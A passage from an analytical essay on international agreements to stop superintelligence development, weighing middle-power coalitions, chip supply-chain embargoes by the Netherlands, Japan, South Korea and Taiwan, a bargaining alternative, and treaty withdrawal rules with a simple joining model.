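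Bringing in a superpower would be harder still. Countries other than the United States and China produce about 57% of world GDP. If all of them joined, they could attract a superpower whose cost was below 3.85. If the United States joined too, the threshold for China would rise to about 5.15. This supports the drafters' point that the first superpower to join would put heavy pressure on the second, but the first would have to join without that pressure.

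### What the chipmaking states could withhold

A coalition of middle powers would have more influence over chips than one would expect from its GDP. MIRI argues that control of chips, factories and cloud access can make a treaty effective without worldwide membership. How quickly an embargo would affect a superpower depends on who imposes it.

Chatham House describes ASML's monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet machines as a source of geopolitical leverage for the Netherlands. A Dutch embargo on new machines would take effect slowly, because chip factories could keep using the ones they have. Withdrawing maintenance would hurt them sooner. But the machines contain American parts, including light sources that an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate by blocking ASML's supply of those parts. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, thinks that determined middle powers could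 use single links in the supply chain to slow AI, but notes that restricting ASML's exports might not suit Dutch or European economic interests.

South Korea could act faster, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that new AI processors need. Micron, the American producer, could still supply part of what the United States needs. South Korea also relies on American troops and nuclear protection against North Korea, so a quarrel with Washington would be especially dangerous for it.

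Japanese companies supply much of the world's silicon wafers and most of its advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits. In 2019, during a political dispute, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other materials to South Korea. South Korean manufacturers avoided a serious interruption and found other suppliers for some of what they needed. Japan's position in photoresist is still strong, but the episode suggests that using control over a supply as leverage encourages customers to reduce their dependence on it.

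An embargo by Taiwan could have the quickest effect of all, since TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, but Taiwan is also the least able to impose one. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and Taiwan gets most of its arms from the United States. If Taiwan embargoed the United States, it could lose the support it needs to deter an invasion. An embargo against China would change less, because American rules already stop TSMC from making China's best AI chips. Taiwan probably could not sign the treaty, but it could promise to follow the terms, as it did with the Montreal Protocol on ozone. TSMC's new factories in Arizona will gradually reduce the effect of a Taiwanese embargo.

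Even a complete embargo by all four would leave existing chips running. The United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, if its share of the stock matched its share of supply. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^27 FLOP in two days. An embargo would mainly stop the stock from growing. If the stock would otherwise have doubled every nine months, then after 18 months the United States would have a quarter of the compute it had expected. That is a serious setback, but the drafters' group concluded in earlier work that a superpower could probably build a domestic supply chain within a few years.

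### Pressure, dependence and escalation

Critics of the middle-power proposal doubt that its members would stay together. One pointed out in an online discussion that the United States has many ways to press countries individually, for example by threatening one with a tariff and offering another a better trade deal. China has its own methods. In the joining model, a punishment worth 1 for each joiner raises the tipping point from 40% to 60%. A punishment worth 3 raises it to 100%, and nobody joins.

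One of the drafters accepted the criticism and said the group had not had time to address it in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, which could hold a large coalition together but would also make governments more reluctant to join. More fundamentally, he replied, middle powers have to believe in the danger. A government that joined for some lesser reason would be much easier to bribe than one whose leaders thought superintelligence would at best leave their state at the mercy of a superpower.

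Members also depend on the countries they would punish. Their companies and public services use American AI, and many of their armies rely on American equipment and intelligence. Brookings advises middle powers to build enough capacity and choice to keep this dependence from becoming subordination, without cutting off valuable partnerships. A ban on AI services from non-members would cut off such partnerships when the treaty took effect. If the loss changed the benefit of membership from 1 to −1, the tipping point would rise from 40% to 80%. Members could reduce this loss by phasing in the ban as they developed alternatives, but the pressure on the superpowers would then build more slowly.

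The superpowers might also decide that the penalties are worth enduring. If a government sees a 20% chance of a decisive advantage worth 100 units to it, it will accept sanctions that do it 15 units of harm. If it sees only a 10% chance, the same sanctions should deter it. The drafters agree that timing is critical, because sanctions that work while superintelligence seems distant could fail once leaders think it is two to five years away. The drafter who answered the critic said he would be surprised if the coalition formed early enough to avoid using any of its penalties. In the worse cases, he hoped economic measures would delay the superpowers while middle powers prepared a military deterrent, which he thought had a good chance of working.

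That hope is hard to reconcile with the group's earlier analysis. The group found that middle powers with nuclear weapons could try to deter dangerous AI development, but that their red lines would be vague and they would have no small steps to take before the final one. A superpower might therefore not believe the threat, or might misjudge where the line was. The new agreement adds some of the missing steps, namely sanctions and embargoes, but going from an embargo to force is still a very large step. A claim of self-defence would also meet the same legal objections as MIRI's protective actions, with weaker states now threatening stronger ones. If the superpower struck first, the members without nuclear weapons would be the easiest targets.

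### Trading chips for access instead

Forethought recommends nearly the opposite strategy. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence first and thinks middle powers should bargain with the United States, which needs their help to stay ahead of China. They would keep supplying chips and diplomatic support, and in return demand AI on the same commercial terms American companies get and comparable access for their armed forces.

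Middle powers could strengthen their position by hosting secure data centres for American developers, investing in those developers, and using AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive. They would also need a believable alternative to the United States. Forethought concludes that China is the only one, so middle powers would have to be willing to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment if the United States refused them access. Forethought admits that this is far outside current politics.

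The United States might break the bargain once it had superintelligence and no longer needed its allies. Forethought proposes that the allies demand the means to disable American data centres if access stopped. They would also insist on a superintelligence designed to refuse to attack or dominate them. Forethought concedes that this might require the United States to hand over military and political power to AI permanently, and that it would be very hard to verify that humans could not take that power back.

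This strategy has clear advantages for a government that mainly fears being left behind, because it brings benefits from the first day and needs no large coalition. But it does little for a government that fears superintelligence itself, because it helps the leading developer go faster. Forethought thinks that middle powers could ask for a pause if the United States seemed about to dominate the world, but that Washington might refuse.

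The two strategies also depend on the same chip supply. A country that has promised the United States a steady supply in return for access cannot easily threaten to withhold it. In the joining model, each such deal raises *c* because it gives the state more to lose by joining. By offering good terms to only the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, the United States could deprive a middle-power treaty of most of its influence over chips without punishing any country.

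### Rules for leaving

Exit terms affect how long a treaty lasts and who is willing to join. Most arms control treaties let a member leave at short notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

| Treaty | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Explain the reasons to members and the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Extraordinary events |
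| INF Treaty | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Landmine treaty | 6 months | Does not take effect during an armed conflict involving the leaver |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | None |
| Montreal Protocol | 1 year | Only after four years under its limits |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 12 months | Extraordinary events, and surrender or disable AI hardware |

A notice period gives the other members time to respond, but a state can get around it. In March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. When it resumed its withdrawal in January 2003, it said it needed to wait only the one remaining day. Ukraine could not leave the landmine treaty while at war, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

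Under a compute cap, what happens to a departing member's chips matters more than how much notice it gives. A member that kept 100,000 H100s could start a run of 10^26 FLOP on the day its withdrawal took effect and finish 29 days later. The draft by Scher and colleagues would therefore require a departing state to remove its large clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory, or make them permanently unusable, during the 12-month notice period. The state would leave with almost no AI hardware and would probably need 18 to 30 months to build a new data centre, assuming it could get chips at all. It would also remain subject to protective actions. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond what they readily find in earlier treaties.

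No earlier treaty shows that a great power would comply. If the United States or China decided to leave because its supreme interests were in danger, it would hardly hand over the hardware it wanted for its defence. It would also presumably keep its seat on the two-member council throughout the notice period. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and mention three stronger mechanisms, none of which they include in the draft:

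- The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips.
- Members could jointly control hardware licences and stop renewing them for a state that left.
- Members could put important clusters in third countries, which could seize or destroy them.

Each would make leaving harder, but the first would also let a rival cripple a country's AI systems during an unrelated crisis. A state that fears being trapped may refuse to join. In the illustrative model, if a state saw a 10% chance that it would one day have to leave, and losing its chips would lower its payoff by 5, the exit rule would lower its expected payoff from joining by 0.5 and raise the tipping point from 40% to 50%. Negotiators could reduce that expected loss by starting with an easy exit and tightening the terms on an agreed schedule as membership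 grows, since a state has less reason to leave when few others remain outside.
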